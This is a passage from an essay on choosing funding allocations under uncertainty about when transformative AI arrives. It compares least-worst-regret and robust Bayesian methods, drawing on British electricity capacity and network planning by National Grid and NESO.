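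An analyst can also bound the relative probabilities of some scenarios and not others. In the 2015 capacity case, Anderson arranged 40 scenarios into five families, each with a core scenario and seven variants. He required each variant to be no more likely than its core and at least a tenth as likely, but set no limits on the probabilities of the families themselves. These bounds changed the recommended capacity only from 47.79 to 47.65 gigawatts. A board could treat early and late AI arrival as two such families.

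### Too much aversion to ambiguity

People who think about where to give have argued over whether minimising the worst regret is too averse to ambiguity, that is, whether it means giving up too much to avoid relying on unknown probabilities. Critics say the rule is as averse to ambiguity as a rule can be because it ignores likelihood, so a donor who follows it may forgo an enormous gain, or neglect a much likelier disaster, to guard against one remote possibility. They add that removing the least plausible scenarios only brings back arbitrary judgement, since someone has to decide what is plausible.

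In the illustrative table, the expected loss from this caution depends on the funder's beliefs. Someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance can expect 88.5 units from L and 58.2 from the 57% split, so the hedge gives up about a third of the expected good. At a 40% chance, the same hedge gives up 2.3 units. The critics are therefore right about a funder with firm beliefs far from break-even, but such a funder has little reason to use the rule.

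Defenders reply that there are sensible ways to choose scenarios. Climate researchers, for example, share a set of socioeconomic pathways that many experts developed together, and the people a policy affects can help decide which futures it should withstand. A shared set of AI arrival dates would make it harder for each funder to pick convenient ones. It would not answer the critics' main objection, though, because very unlikely dates would still count as much as likely ones.

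A more cautious proposal is to reject a plan only if another plan beats it under every plausible assumption. Few people would object to this, but its supporters worry that it might rule out nothing, since even research or training could be misused. If the budget can be divided and S is available, the rule would remove L, because some mixtures of A and S beat L at both dates, but it can't help a funder choose between A and L.

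### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

British energy planners have debated whether to leave probabilities out of decisions involving large sums. *Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kvekvetsia, 2016) reports that by 2016 National Grid used least worst regret to plan the network, decide how much generating capacity to buy at auction, and buy reserves. National Grid valued the method because it works when probabilities are unknown, provided the scenarios cover a credible range.

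Kvekvetsia, an economic consultant, tested this with National Grid's choice of capacity for 2017/18. The regrets below are in millions of pounds.

| Capacity | Warm winter | Base case | Cold winter | 2.8 GW not delivered | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.0 GW | 0 | 83 | 245 | 1,075 | 1,075 |
| 52.8 GW | 40 | 0 | 22 | 262 | 262 |
| 53.8 GW | 82 | 13 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| 55.6 GW | 167 | 79 | 34 | 0 | 167 |

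The least worst regret rule gave a capacity of 53.8 gigawatts. Kvekvetsia then varied the probability of the last scenario, non-delivery, and divided the remainder equally among the other three. That capacity also had the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of non-delivery was between about 6% and 42%, so planners who disagreed about the probability within that range could still have agreed on the capacity. The funder's undivided budget has no such middle option, because the better choice switches between A and L at a single point within the range of current forecasts.

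Least worst regret caused more trouble in network planning. Kvekvetsia quotes a December 2015 letter in which Ofgem complained that combining the method with an overly optimistic scenario could lead to inefficient plans. In their 2020 advice to Ofgem, Dent and colleagues added that planners' beliefs about likelihood still affect the result through their choice of scenarios. They suggested giving decision-makers an interactive tool to vary the probabilities and see how the best decision changes, rather than relying on a single set of probabilities.

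NESO, the system operator that took over National Grid's planning role, commissioned a review of the method for its new Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP). NESO was moving from several scenarios to a single pathway for the nearer term, and doubted that a cautious rule designed to compare scenarios would encourage enough early investment. In *CSNP*, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) of the University of Edinburgh called the method's supposed objectivity "illusory" because the choice depends crucially on which scenarios the planner includes, and a scenario can only be included or excluded.

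They also rejected a version that multiplies each scenario's regret by a weight before taking the largest. They could find no theory in which those weights are probabilities, and choosing them takes as much subjective judgement as choosing probabilities. In capacity planning, they found that lowering the weight on an extreme scenario changes nothing until the scenario suddenly stops affecting the result.

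The team recommended robust Bayesian analysis. The planner gives each scenario a probability and finds the decision with the lowest expected cost, then varies the probabilities, the costs and the scenarios themselves. A decision is robust if it stays best, or close to best, as these change. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) recommended the same method in *CSNP*, the main report of the same project, after scoring four methods and ranking least worst regret second.

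Palmer and colleagues applied least worst regret and a Bayesian analysis to five possible network reinforcements, which can be combined in 32 ways, under four scenarios. Building all five was the best plan under least worst regret, and it had the lowest expected cost in 99.4% of the sampled combinations of probabilities. They then raised the cost of that plan in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%. The best plan under least worst regret became one with four reinforcements. The result of the Bayesian analysis changed too, but its new preferred plan was best in only 57% of the samples, so planners could at least see that the decision was close.

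Palmer and colleagues call such percentages "confidence", but a funder should be wary of the word. A is better than L for every probability of early arrival from 43% to 100%, so an even sweep from 0 to 100% would give 57% confidence in A. That figure is not evidence about when AI will arrive. The sweep gives a 95% chance of early arrival the same weight as a 30% chance, and the average probability across it is 50%. It would be more useful to report the break-even probability, 43%, so that each trustee can compare it with their own forecast.

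NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Decision Making Tool (CSNP)* (2025), which closed the project in June 2025, proposed exploring the Bayesian framework as an input to a methodology still under development. In April 2026, NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) set out a cost-benefit analysis that compares network designs against one chosen energy pathway. Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) accepted the methodology on condition that NESO submit a framework for sensitivity tests by the end of 2027. The tests are meant to show whether decisions still hold under credible changes in costs, delivery dates or market conditions.

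Capacity auctions still use least worst regret, but with a "risk premium" added to the result. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) supports NESO's recommendation to buy 5.0 gigawatts for 2027/28, including a premium of 0.4 gigawatts. NESO now simulates more of the uncertainty and uses fewer separate scenarios, so without the premium the rule would have given less security than in earlier years. The panel accepts the premium as a stopgap and wants NESO to clarify how the method will become fully probabilistic. This is a fairly clear case of planners correcting the rule by hand because its result changed with the set of scenarios.

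### How much of this applies to AI arrival

The criticism that least worst regret is not objective applies fully to the funder's table, because the table's answer depends heavily on the choice of dates. The recommended replacement, explicit probabilities, is harder to apply here. Dent and colleagues preferred it for the grid because the grid's possible futures are well understood and its decisions are limited and clearly defined. They accept that where people cannot agree on probabilities, it may be enough to bound them. AI arrival is much closer to that case, since forecasters disagree by decades and often forecast different events, and there are no past arrivals to test their forecasts against.

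In other respects the funder has an easier task than NESO. Its table has two or three options instead of 32, so the funder can show the effect of every probability on one page. It can also use published numerical forecasts, whereas a public planner may think it improper to put odds on what the government will do. And NESO can plan around a single pathway partly because ministers can endorse it and help to bring it about, but no funder can choose when transformative AI arrives.

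A private foundation also has less need to look neutral than a public body whose decisions enrich some firms and not others. Its trustees can agree which years count as early, then each give a range for the probability that transformative AI arrives in those years. If all the ranges lie on the same side of 43%, the illustrative table gives no reason to hedge. Otherwise, the trustees can take the 57% split, knowing that it is a compromise between their forecasts and that the payoffs determine its exact size.
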